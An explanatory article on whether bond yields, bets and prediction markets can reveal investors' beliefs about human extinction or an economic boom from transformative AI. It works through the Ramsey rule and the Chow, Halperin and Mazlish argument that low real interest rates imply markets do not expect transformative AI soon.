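# Can interest rates, markets and bets reveal beliefs about human extinction from AI?

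## Prices, bets and beliefs: the background

People reveal something about their expectations when they buy, sell or bet. Economists routinely use the prices of financial contracts to estimate how likely investors think it is that inflation will be high or share prices will fall, and some have tried to estimate belief in human extinction from artificial intelligence in the same way. They have looked mainly at long-term government debt, whose real interest rates (interest after subtracting inflation) ought to be higher if savers expected to be dead, or very rich, before the debt falls due. They have also studied bets between named individuals and prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

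Two episodes brought the question into the debate about AI. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, on whether AI would end the world by 2030. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their money and careers, that real interest rates were too low for investors to expect AI to cause either human extinction or an economic boom soon. The argument reached economists the same month through *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the blog Marginal Revolution.

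### Bets as a measure of belief

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds they will accept when betting on it. Someone who would risk $1 to gain $3 if it rains tomorrow, but not to gain $2, puts the chance of rain between 25% and 33%.

Bets are appealing as evidence of what people believe because losing one costs money, while talk is free. The economist Alex Tabarrok has called a bet "a tax on bullshit", and argued on Marginal Revolution (2013) that people make fewer careless claims when they may have to pay for them.

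A bet can still mislead others about the bettor's beliefs. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* excerpts the economics blogger Noah Smith, who pointed out that the risk in a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. A farmer who thinks drought unlikely might bet on it anyway, to make up some of the loss if the harvest fails. Someone might also bet both ways with two acquaintances at different odds, which would guarantee a profit and reveal nothing about what they expect to happen. Tabarrok granted that such cases exist but thought them unusual, because most bets are about things that have no second market to trade in.

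### How a price implies a probability

A market lets many people bet on the same event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise, and sells for 30 cents. Someone who thinks the candidate has a 40% chance of winning would buy it, expecting to collect 40 cents on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% would sell it for 30 cents, expecting to pay out 20 cents on average. Only someone who thinks the chance is exactly 30% has no reason to trade. That 30% is the implied probability, the probability at which the price would be fair.

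Why should the price settle anywhere near the average opinion? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model in which traders are moderately cautious: an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. Each trader then wants to hold

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where y is the trader's wealth, q is the trader's probability for the event and π is the price. A negative x means selling. Give two traders $1,000 each and let one believe 40% and the other 20%. At 30 cents the first wants to buy 476 contracts and the second wants to sell 476, so 30 cents is the price at which they deal. If the first trader has $3,000, the price has to rise to 35 cents before purchases and sales match. The price is an average of beliefs in which richer traders count for more.

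With other degrees of caution, the price no longer exactly matches the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was typically within a percentage point when opinions were not too far apart, and that it was widest for prices near zero or $1. An error of one point hardly matters for an election, but for an event that people put at 1%, it is as large as the probability being measured.

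### Why a price is not a pure probability

A bigger complication is that a price depends on both how likely an outcome is and how much a dollar would be worth if it happened. The election example works because a dollar is worth about the same to most traders whoever wins. But a household may pay a lot to insure against a flood or the loss of a job, even if it thinks either is highly unlikely, because money would be scarce afterwards, as Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) noted in *Market-Based Probabilities*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

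Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a flood next year is 10%, and that a dollar is worth twice as much to them after a flood as in a dry year. Multiplying each probability by the worth of a dollar in that outcome gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the flood and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the dry year. The flood's share of the total is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%. Leaving interest aside, a contract that pays $1 after a flood will therefore sell for about 18 cents, even though everyone thinks the chance of a flood is 10%. Economists call the 18% a market-based or risk-neutral probability. If the event were instead a boom in which a dollar was worth half as much as usual, the contract would sell for about 5 cents at the same 10% probability.

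Real markets show gaps of this size. Buyers of a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if, for example, a severe enough hurricane strikes. At the end of August 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (2026), investors in these bonds earned 5.05% a year for bearing the risk, on top of ordinary interest, against an expected loss of 2.50%. Reading the 5.05% as a forecast of losses would therefore have given about twice the expected figure. Some of the difference may be compensation for holding something that is hard to sell, which is unrelated to the worth of a dollar after a hurricane. Feldman and colleagues note the same distortion in option prices. They add that options on extreme outcomes trade very little, so the Minneapolis Fed had to extrapolate for the outcomes that usually interest people most.

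### When the event is everyone's death

Now suppose the contract pays $1 if humanity dies out before 2040. Someone who sells it for 30 cents cannot lose, because they keep the money if humanity survives and have nobody to pay if it doesn't. A dollar that arrives after everyone is dead buys nothing, so even a person who is 90% sure of extinction has no reason to pay one cent for the contract. The flood formula gives the same answer, because the payout is worth 0 to the buyer and any probability multiplied by 0 is 0. A buyer might hope to resell the contract at a higher price as alarm spread, but the next buyer would have the same problem.

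Reversing the contract does not help much. A promise to pay $1 in 2040 if humanity still exists should sell for the same price as an equally safe loan maturing in 2040, because the buyer could not spend the money from either one if humanity were extinct. People who fear extinction may still value money in 2040 less than money today. If their fear shows up anywhere, it should be in the terms on which people exchange money now for money later. That means interest rates, or a private bet in which, as Caplan (2026) puts it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "the optimist prepays the pessimist."

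The argument depends on everyone dying, so the definition of extinction matters. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, describes it as the loss of virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit, with any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. "Global catastrophe" is a looser term, with one proposed threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and another at the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that even a large nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. "Existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

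Survivable disasters and extinction affect prices in nearly opposite ways. Someone holding a contract that pays out if a disaster kills a tenth of humanity has about a 90% chance of being alive to collect, and would probably need the money badly, so the contract's price should be higher than the probability of the disaster. A contract that pays out on extinction is worth nothing, because nobody would be alive to collect. People who fear a poor but survivable future also have a reason to save more, and economists expect this extra saving to push real interest rates down, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. People who expect extinction don't have this reason to save.

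AI could in principle cause either kind of disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists its use in war, its acceleration of dangerous science, and loss of control over a system more capable than humans, but ties only the last closely to extinction. A trader worried about AI may therefore have a survivable disaster in mind and trade accordingly.

### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

If a savings account pays 5% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the saver can buy about 2% more than before. That 2% is the real interest rate. Anyone can work it out for past years, but it is harder to work out for the next thirty years because nobody knows what inflation will be.

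Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. In the United States they are called TIPS, and the US Treasury explains in *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* that the government fixes the interest rate but adjusts the principal, the sum on which it pays interest, as consumer prices change. On a $1,000 bond with a 1.5% rate, a 3% rise in prices lifts the principal to $1,030 and the yearly interest from $15 to $15.45. The holder's return in purchasing power stays about the same whatever inflation does, so investors can read a real interest rate directly from the bond's price. Chow and colleagues prefer these bonds to ordinary ones for that reason, but acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because it also includes compensation for risk and for difficulty in trading.

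A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid. Yields rise when prices fall. In an example from the *Investor Bulletin* of the SEC, the US securities regulator, an investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond that pays 3% a year. A year later new bonds pay 4%, so nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price drops to $925. A buyer at that price collects $30 a year plus a $75 gain when the government repays the full $1,000, for a yield of 4%.

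Duration measures how much a bond's price changes when interest rates change. *Brush Up on Bonds*, by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, gives the rule of thumb that if interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price. The SEC's bond lost 7.5%, so its duration was roughly 7.5. Bonds with more years to run generally have higher durations. Traders measure small rate changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 10 basis points would lower the price of a bond with a duration of 20 by about 2%.

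As Chow and colleagues point out in an appendix to their post, the price of any asset is today's value of the money it will bring in later, and the interest rate sets how heavily investors discount that money. An asset that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 when the rate is 5% and $62.50 when it is 8%. If long-term real rates are badly wrong, the prices of nearly all assets are wrong too.

### Transformative AI and the efficient market hypothesis

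These rates are supposed to register the arrival of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences.

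Economic models often represent the idea as growth of 30% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in under three years and is nearly 14 times as large after a decade. At 2% growth, it takes 35 years to double and is about 1.2 times as large after a decade. The 30% growth happens if the AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its makers and humanity want. If it is unaligned, Chow and colleagues assume that everyone dies.

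Chow and colleagues' inference from bond yields to beliefs also relies on the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. If everyone could see that a share selling for $100 today would fetch $120 next week, its owners would refuse to sell at $100 and buyers would bid the price up at once. The hypothesis allows prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues think the current price of any security is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

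Testing whether market prices are right is difficult because any test also tests the theory of what the right price would be, as the economist Eugene Fama explained in 1970. Suppose that thirty-year inflation-linked bonds yield 2%, and that a model predicts they would yield 5% if investors expected transformative AI within a couple of decades. Investors may be right not to expect it, or they may have overlooked public evidence that they should. Or the model may be wrong about how that expectation would affect interest rates, in which case the 2% yield is no evidence about investors' beliefs.

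## Why expected extinction should raise real interest rates

An interest rate is the price of having money now instead of later, so the theory can start with one person deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year.

### The Ramsey rule

Someone who lends a dollar gives up what it would have bought this year and gets 1 + r dollars to spend next year, where r is the real interest rate. Next year's dollars may be worth less to them for two reasons. People are impatient, which economists represent by discounting anything a year away at some rate ρ. People who expect to be richer next year will also care less about an extra dollar then, because they buy what they need most first. A common formula makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to C^−σ for someone who spends C a year. A person who spends twice as much then values an extra dollar half as much if σ = 1 and a quarter as much if σ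 = 2.

The lender is indifferent when the dollar given up and the repayment are worth the same:

C₀^−σ = (1 + r) × C₁^−σ / (1 + ρ)

Here C₀ is spending this year and C₁ is spending next year. If g is the growth rate between them, this rearranges to

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ, or roughly r = ρ + σg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring belief by bets. Someone with ρ = 1% and σ = 1 who will spend $50,000 this year and $51,000 next year needs 1.01 × 1.02 ≈ 1.03 dollars back for each dollar lent, so they lend only at about 3% or more.

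The rate that leaves one person indifferent becomes the market rate because every borrower needs a lender. If everybody resembled this person and the rate were 1%, they would all want to borrow against next year's larger income and nobody would lend. Borrowers would bid the rate up to 3%, where people are content to spend what they have.

Now let there be a probability h that humanity dies out before the loan falls due. The repayment does the lender some good only if the world survives, so its value shrinks by the factor 1 − h, and the rate has to make up for that:

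1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ / (1 − h), or roughly r = ρ + h + σg.

An extinction hazard of 1% a year raises the rate in the example from 3% to about 4.1%. Chow and colleagues include the chance of death in ρ, which gives the same result.

They also give an extreme case. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will be the same as now. At an interest rate of 0% you would be glad to borrow $10, because you expect to repay only $5 on average. Nobody who shares your view would lend to you on those terms. They would want $20 back, which is an interest rate of 100%. (The rough formula would give 50% here. It works only when h is small.)

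### How large the signal is

A more typical worry is a moderate probability of extinction over several decades, and it has a surprisingly small effect on yields.

If a bond makes a single payment in T years, a buyer who puts the probability of extinction before then at p will pay only 1 − p times what they would otherwise have paid. Because a yield is a return per year, this one-off discount raises the yield of a long bond only slightly, by about −ln(1 − p)/T. If p is 10% and T is 30, the price falls by a tenth and the yield rises by 0.105/30, or 0.35 percentage points.

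| Probability of extinction before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 20-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.26 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.53 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.23 points | 1.12 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 3.47 points | 2.31 points |

Thirty-year real yields can move by more than 0.35 points for reasons unrelated to extinction. During 2022 the US yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Extinction fears alone would have caused a rise that large only if investors had gone from seeing no risk to seeing a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years. Yields are therefore a decent test of whether investors expect extinction within a few years, but a poor test of whether they see a 10% chance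 of it over a generation.

Comparing yields at different maturities gives some information about when investors expect extinction. If the whole 10% risk falls in the first ten years, the ten-year yield rises by 1.05 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.35. If the hazard is the same in each of the thirty years, both rise by 0.35. In practice, inflation news and central bank policy also affect short and long yields differently.

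### Why a boom and an extinction look alike

In the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate depends on growth as well as the risk of death. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, the real rate is 3% if growth is certain to be 2%, and 31% if growth is certain to be 30%. This example treats the boom as certain, while extinction is uncertain, so it doesn't show that a boom would be easier to detect.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% ten years from now and stays there. After twenty years of such growth, people would be spending about 128 times as much as at 2% growth, so with σ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% as much to them. Someone buying a thirty-year bond today would therefore place almost no value on being repaid in that case, just as they would place none on being repaid after extinction. The 10% chance of a boom adds 0.35 points to the bond's yield, the same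 as a 10% chance of extinction to two decimal places.

Economists express this with the stochastic discount factor, which assigns each possible future a number for how much investors today value an extra dollar in that future. In the earlier flood example, the numbers were 2 after a flood and 1 in a dry year. Economists price an asset by multiplying its payout in each future by that future's number and probability, then adding up the results.

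Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, observe that an extra dollar could have no value in two quite different futures. Nobody would be left to spend it after extinction, and nobody would need it in a "post-scarcity" economy, where everyone can consume as much as they like. In their model, owning assets stops mattering after a single random date, and prices are the same whether that date brings catastrophe or utopia. A high interest rate therefore can't reveal which outcome investors expect. In the calibrated version of the 2023 argument, changing the chance that transformative AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% raised the predicted thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

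Growth raises real rates less reliably than extinction risk does, because it raises them only if it makes extra money less valuable. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) examined the main families of economic model, including ones with borrowing limits and ones with overlapping generations, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of their post. A higher risk of death raised the real rate in all of them. Growth did so in most, but not if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep an extra dollar as useful as before.

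### A test that takes extinction out of the price

Andrews and Farboodi also describe a way to tell when extinction cannot be the whole explanation for a price change. If extinction were impossible, two assets that pay out on the same date thirty years from now might sell for 60 cents and 30 cents. If investors put the chance of extinction before that date at 10%, the prices fall to 54 cents and 27 cents. The first still costs twice as much as the second, so a change in that ratio must have some other cause.

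The price of any asset that pays on a given date equals the probability that money still matters then, multiplied by what the asset would be worth if money does matter. Dividing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date cancels the probability. So if the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as inflation or how rich the survivors will be.

Extinction risk cancels out of a comparison between two bonds only if they mature at the same time. If people start to fear extinction in year ten, a thirty-year bond loses value against a two-year bond, because the two-year bond will have paid out by then. As a check on their study of how yields move when AI companies release new models, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones of the same maturity. The ratio moved at long maturities, so they rejected the hypothesis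 that a changed chance of extinction or post-scarcity explained all of the movement in yields. That chance may still have changed, since a change would not affect the ratio.

### Disasters that people survive

Most economic research on catastrophe concerns events that people live through. Thomas Rietz in 1988 and Robert Barro in 2006 proposed that fear of rare economic disasters could explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. In such a disaster, spending collapses and shares crash. Investors accept a lower yield on safe bonds because these still pay when they most need the money. As Chow and colleagues point out, extinction can't help explain the gap between shares and bonds, because both would return −100%.

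A risk of extinction raises the interest rate, while a risk of a disaster that people survive lowers it. If ρ and g are zero, the rate is 0% without either risk. A 1% chance of extinction next year makes a dollar promised for next year worth 0.99 today, so the rate is about 1%. Now suppose the 1% chance is instead of a disaster that halves everyone's spending. With σ = 1, a dollar after the disaster is worth twice as much as usual, so the promise is worth 0.99 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 today and the rate is about −1%. With σ = 2, a dollar after the disaster is worth four times as much as usual and the rate is about −3%.

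Now suppose that investors see a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a 1% yearly chance of economic ruin. With σ = 1, the promise is worth 0.98 + 0 + 0.02 = 1, so the interest rate stays at 0%, the same as if they saw no chance of either.

Economists call the extra saving behind the lower rate precautionary saving, and uncertainty in general produces it, not only disasters. If growth varies around its average in roughly the usual bell-shaped way, the Ramsey rule gains a negative term:

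r = ρ + σg − ½σ² × variance of growth.

With σ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term lowers the real interest rate by less than a tenth of a point. If AI made people so unsure about their future spending that the standard deviation rose to 10 points, the term would lower the rate by 2 points, nearly enough to cancel the effect of a 50% chance of extinction over thirty years.

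The same contrast appears in share prices. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that value AI shares partly as insurance against a sudden AI takeoff, and pay more for them as the takeoff becomes more likely. In the model, a higher chance that the takeoff kills everyone lowers the value of both AI shares and other shares, though only slightly when a takeoff is improbable.

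### Whether it makes sense to plan for the end

This assumes that people who expect to die would rather spend than save. Some critics disagree, citing the card-game advice to "play to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is the queen of hearts should play as if it will be, because if it isn't, nothing they do matters. Likewise, the critics argue, if extinction comes then your finances never mattered, so you should plan for the worlds in which you survive.

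Suppose the Earth has a 50% chance of exploding tomorrow. Someone offers a homeowner $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. In expected dollars she gains $250,000, because she gets $1 million for certain and has a 50% chance of giving up a home worth $1.5 million. But if she counts only how she ends up, she gains nothing if the Earth explodes and loses $500,000 if it doesn't.

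The right way of counting depends on what she can buy before tomorrow. A million dollars can't do much in a day, so she should probably refuse, as the card player would. But she might gladly accept $100 for a good dinner tonight and agree to repay $150 the day after tomorrow. Interest rates depend on many small exchanges like that one, and people who have years before the feared date have far more ways to use the money.

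Over a longer period, the theory does predict a large change in behaviour. Take someone with $5 million who had planned to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years, and who learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. With σ = 1 and no interest, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if she is still alive, $91,000 a year after that. But switching benefits her only about as much as having 3% more to spend every year, and borrowing could easily cost more than that. So the critics are wrong about the direction in which she should change her spending, but they have a point that she loses little by keeping her original plan. Many people who believe in the danger may therefore never rearrange their finances.

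### Do people who expect to die save less?

The best evidence comes from people whose life expectancy changed. In June 2004 the government of Malawi, where 15% of adults had HIV at the epidemic's peak, began to offer free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the progression of AIDS, at nine clinics. By the end of 2010 nearly 300 clinics offered them. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi* (Baranov and Kohler, 2018) follows the same people before and after the drugs arrived, and compares those living nearer to and farther from a clinic that offered them, by road. The comparison is reasonable because the government used existing clinics, and households near to and far from them had followed similar trends beforehand.

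Halving the distance, a cut of about 6 kilometres for the average person, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. It also led people to expect to live six years longer, and their children got more schooling. The effects were similar among people who tested negative for HIV, who didn't need the drugs but now had less reason to fear dying of AIDS later. Earnings didn't change. Baranov and Kohler conclude that people saved more because they expected to live longer, though they can't rule out that reduced stress played a part.

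Baranov and Kohler estimate that in Malawi each extra year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. A constant extinction risk that adds up to 10% over thirty years would take an average of about 2.7 years from someone with forty years left to live. At the Malawian rate, they would save about half a percentage point less of their income. That effect is modest, and the estimate comes from one of the world's poorest countries, where most people are subsistence farmers. Baranov and Kohler also explain that theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect, because people save more if they expect a longer old age but may save less if they expect a longer working life.

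A second Malawian study, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), randomly chose which people to tell about death rates in the population. The study is mainly about sexual behaviour, and abstinence rose by 8% among those who got the information. An earlier version also reported more investment in agriculture, the finding Chow and colleagues cite. Many Malawians had been too pessimistic about their own survival, so the better news plausibly made them look further ahead. But more investment in farming need not mean more saving overall, since households can take the money from other investments.

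Chow and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that cuts life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a degree can't be left to children as a bond can, so someone who skips college may put the tuition money into something that will outlive them. Survey evidence bears more directly on the premise. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found in 2019 that Americans who are pessimistic about their survival save less, even after allowing for differences in income, education and attitude to risk. This is a correlation, and an unmeasured trait could explain both the pessimism and the lower saving.

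### From one person to a whole economy

One person who saves less has no visible effect on interest rates, because somebody else will lend. If everyone wants to save less at the same time, the rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend again. Studies of individuals can therefore support the claim that fear of death reduces saving, but not the claim that reduced saving raises interest rates. The closest thing to a population-wide test that Chow and colleagues found is a study of Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953. That study, too, measured schooling rather than interest rates, and found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

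Extinction, unlike an individual death, also leaves no heirs. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a world in which each person faces a yearly risk of dying and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction. Purely selfish people treat the two risks alike, so if both are 1%, they discount next year by about 2%. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, ignore their own mortality and discount only by the 1% extinction risk. Extinction risk adds its full 1% in both cases. If the model is right, studies of individual deaths understate the effect of extinction on anyone who cares about their children.

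That applies only to people who believe in the risk. Growiec and Prettner note that the M people perceive is what matters, and that people tend to dismiss dangers that have never materialised. A Malawian in 2004 had seen neighbours die of AIDS, and a carrier of the Huntington's gene has a test result, but nobody has seen a human extinction. Individual impatience is also a poor guide to market rates. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while economists who model whole economies usually need a rate of around 5%.

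Chow and colleagues reply that even if consumers are completely short-sighted, the prospect of extinction will affect interest rates as long as investors in financial markets foresee it. In that case, the rate depends on what professional investors believe and whether they can profit from acting on it, which none of the studies of individual mortality tested.

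## The 2023 argument that markets do not expect transformative AI

If professional investors set long-term interest rates, those rates should depend on whether the investors expect transformative AI. In January 2023 Chow and colleagues tried to infer investors' expectations from late-2022 bond yields. They chose bonds partly because there was no market on the question itself. Halperin said in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, that he occasionally searches for a long-horizon, real-money market on advanced AI or very fast growth and has found almost nothing.

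The argument has five steps:

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the next few decades, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to be aligned or unaligned.
2. Long-term real interest rates are low.
3. So investors do not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.
4. Prices in large financial markets usually reflect the public evidence better than any one person's judgement does.
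5. So either transformative AI is probably a long way off, or investors are making an enormous mistake and anyone who knows better can profit from it.

Chow and colleagues considered this market-based forecast the best available "outside view" on when transformative AI will arrive, meaning one that needs no special knowledge of the technology. They also said it was only one of several models that people should weigh.

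### How high rates should have been

At the end of 2022, the US ten-year and thirty-year real rates were both 1.6%. The thirty-year rate had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they paid. The real rate never went above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected on inflation-linked bonds.

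Investors plainly weren't certain of 30% growth, because that would have meant an interest rate of 31%. To estimate the rate if investors saw only a chance of such growth, Chow and colleagues modeled an investor who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive or whether it will be aligned.

Chow and colleagues took the arrival probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain and when computers would have it. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050 in a 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. They smoothed the 2022 figures into a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. The total chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2045, so the investor in the model expects transformative AI a little later than Cotra did.

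In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned and everybody dies. Otherwise, the economy grows by 30% a year from then on. The 15% figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As in the earlier examples, ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

The thirty-year rate depends on how much the investor values a dollar that arrives in 2052. The figures here do not yet include impatience. There is a 36.5% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, in which case people spend 1.7 times as much as today and value the dollar at about 59 cents. If unaligned AI has arrived, the dollar is worth nothing. If aligned AI arrived in 2040, people spend about 40 times as much as today and value the dollar at between 2 and 3 cents. Weighting every possible arrival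 year by its probability gives about 21 cents from the futures without transformative AI and 3 cents from those with aligned AI.

So the investor values the bond's payment at roughly 25 cents, compared with 59 cents if transformative AI were impossible. Over thirty years, that difference adds about 3 percentage points to the yearly return. The model gives a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The unaligned share makes little difference because all the aligned futures together contribute only 3 cents, so replacing them with extinction barely lowers the price.

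Chow and colleagues then varied the arrival dates:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's dates) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI as early as Cotra's dates, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years.

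The last two rows need care because the model keeps the same yearly probability going after the date given. A 50% chance by 2027 becomes a 98% chance by 2052, so nearly everyone who holds a thirty-year bond expects it to be worthless. An investor might instead think there is a 50% chance by 2027 but that, if the technology hasn't arrived by then, it won't arrive for decades. That belief would add only about 2.4 points to the thirty-year yield but about 6 points to the ten-year yield, which was also 1.6%. The case against very short timelines therefore still holds, but the ten-year bond supports it better than the thirty-year bond does.

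The model assumes that AI would affect everyone alike, which is reasonable for extinction but less so for a boom. If only a few people in Silicon Valley got rich, everyone else would still want to save. Chow and colleagues expect rates to rise less in this case, but still to rise, because wealthy people have more influence on asset prices and growth of 30% would be hard to achieve without spreading the benefits.

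As another check, they added a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053. With that change, Cotra's dates raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3. But the model leaves out survivable disasters in which incomes collapse, and these would lower rates much more than stagnation would.

A more serious weakness is that the model gives a rate of 2.8% even when nobody expects transformative AI, while the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity, say that this is a known problem with such models, and advise focusing on the 3-point difference instead of the level. Yet the gap of 1.2 points is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The model therefore can't show whether investors saw no chance and other forces lowered the rate by 1.2 points, or investors saw a 20% chance and other forces lowered it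 by 2.3 points. It provides much stronger evidence against a 50% chance within ten years, because other forces would then have to be lowering the rate by nearly 8 points.

### Whether real rates follow growth

The argument also needs evidence that expected growth raises real rates outside the model. Chow and colleagues plotted the yield on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year against average growth over the following ten years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. For the United States and Britain, they also used growth over fifteen and twenty years. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. A line fitted through the ten-year points predicts growth of 2.6% a year from the American yield of 1.6%, and 0.7% a year from the British yield of −0.2%. They warned that this took the statistics "far too seriously", but both forecasts are far below 30%.

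They also acknowledged defects in the comparison. The periods overlap, so growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011 share nine years. The American data start in 1999 and supply 14 points for the ten-year graph, but only two decades that don't overlap. The four economies tend to speed up and slow down together. Populations were also ageing throughout the period, which may have lowered real rates for reasons unrelated to growth forecasts.

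Ordinary bonds provide a much larger sample, from 39 countries since 1954, and their interest rates were also higher before decades of faster growth. But neither the rates nor the growth figures are adjusted for inflation, which raises both, and Chow and colleagues regard this as much weaker evidence. They found essentially no evidence about extinction from interest rates, so they relied on the studies of individual mortality in Malawi and elsewhere.

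In November 2023 Chow and colleagues turned the post into an academic paper and improved the test. Theory links the real rate to the growth people expect, whether or not it happens, so they used forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. It had collected ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Where a country had no inflation-linked bonds, they could estimate the real rate by subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it.

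Most earlier studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be very inaccurate. In September 2023 American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but forecasters expected 2.7% for the next one. The older method would have made the real rate look one percentage point too low, and in the 2023 model one point separates no chance of transformative AI by 2043 from a chance of nearly 20%.

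When forecasters raised their growth forecast for a country by one point, its ten-year real rate typically rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53 across the various tests. If nothing else moves both forecasts and rates, this average is an estimate of σ, which the 2023 model set at 1. Lowering σ to 0.53 only reduces what Cotra's dates add to the thirty-year rate from 3 points to about 2.5, because someone who has become 40 times richer still values an extra dollar only about a seventh as much as before.

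More worryingly, changes in expected growth account for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues accept that the Ramsey rule is "unlikely to be the full story". The changes they studied are also tiny compared with the 28-point rise in growth that transformative AI would bring. To exclude unreliable observations, they dropped cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though including those cases did not change the direction of the result. They argue that a 28-point rise would outweigh every other influence on real rates, which is plausible, but nobody has data on a change that large.

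### Later versions of the paper

A correlation between growth forecasts and real rates doesn't show that one causes the other. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues were working on a test for causation that used announcements of new patents, which should affect interest rates only by changing growth forecasts. They had no results yet. In December 2024 they reissued the paper as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* and wrote in the abstract that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause higher long-term real interest rates".

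Chow and colleagues revised the paper again in June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi describe its main empirical finding more cautiously, as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues have a good explanation for the conflict. When a central bank raises interest rates, the economy slows for a year or two, so high short-term rates go with low growth. Over decades, prices and wages adjust, and the effect of growth on rates should dominate.

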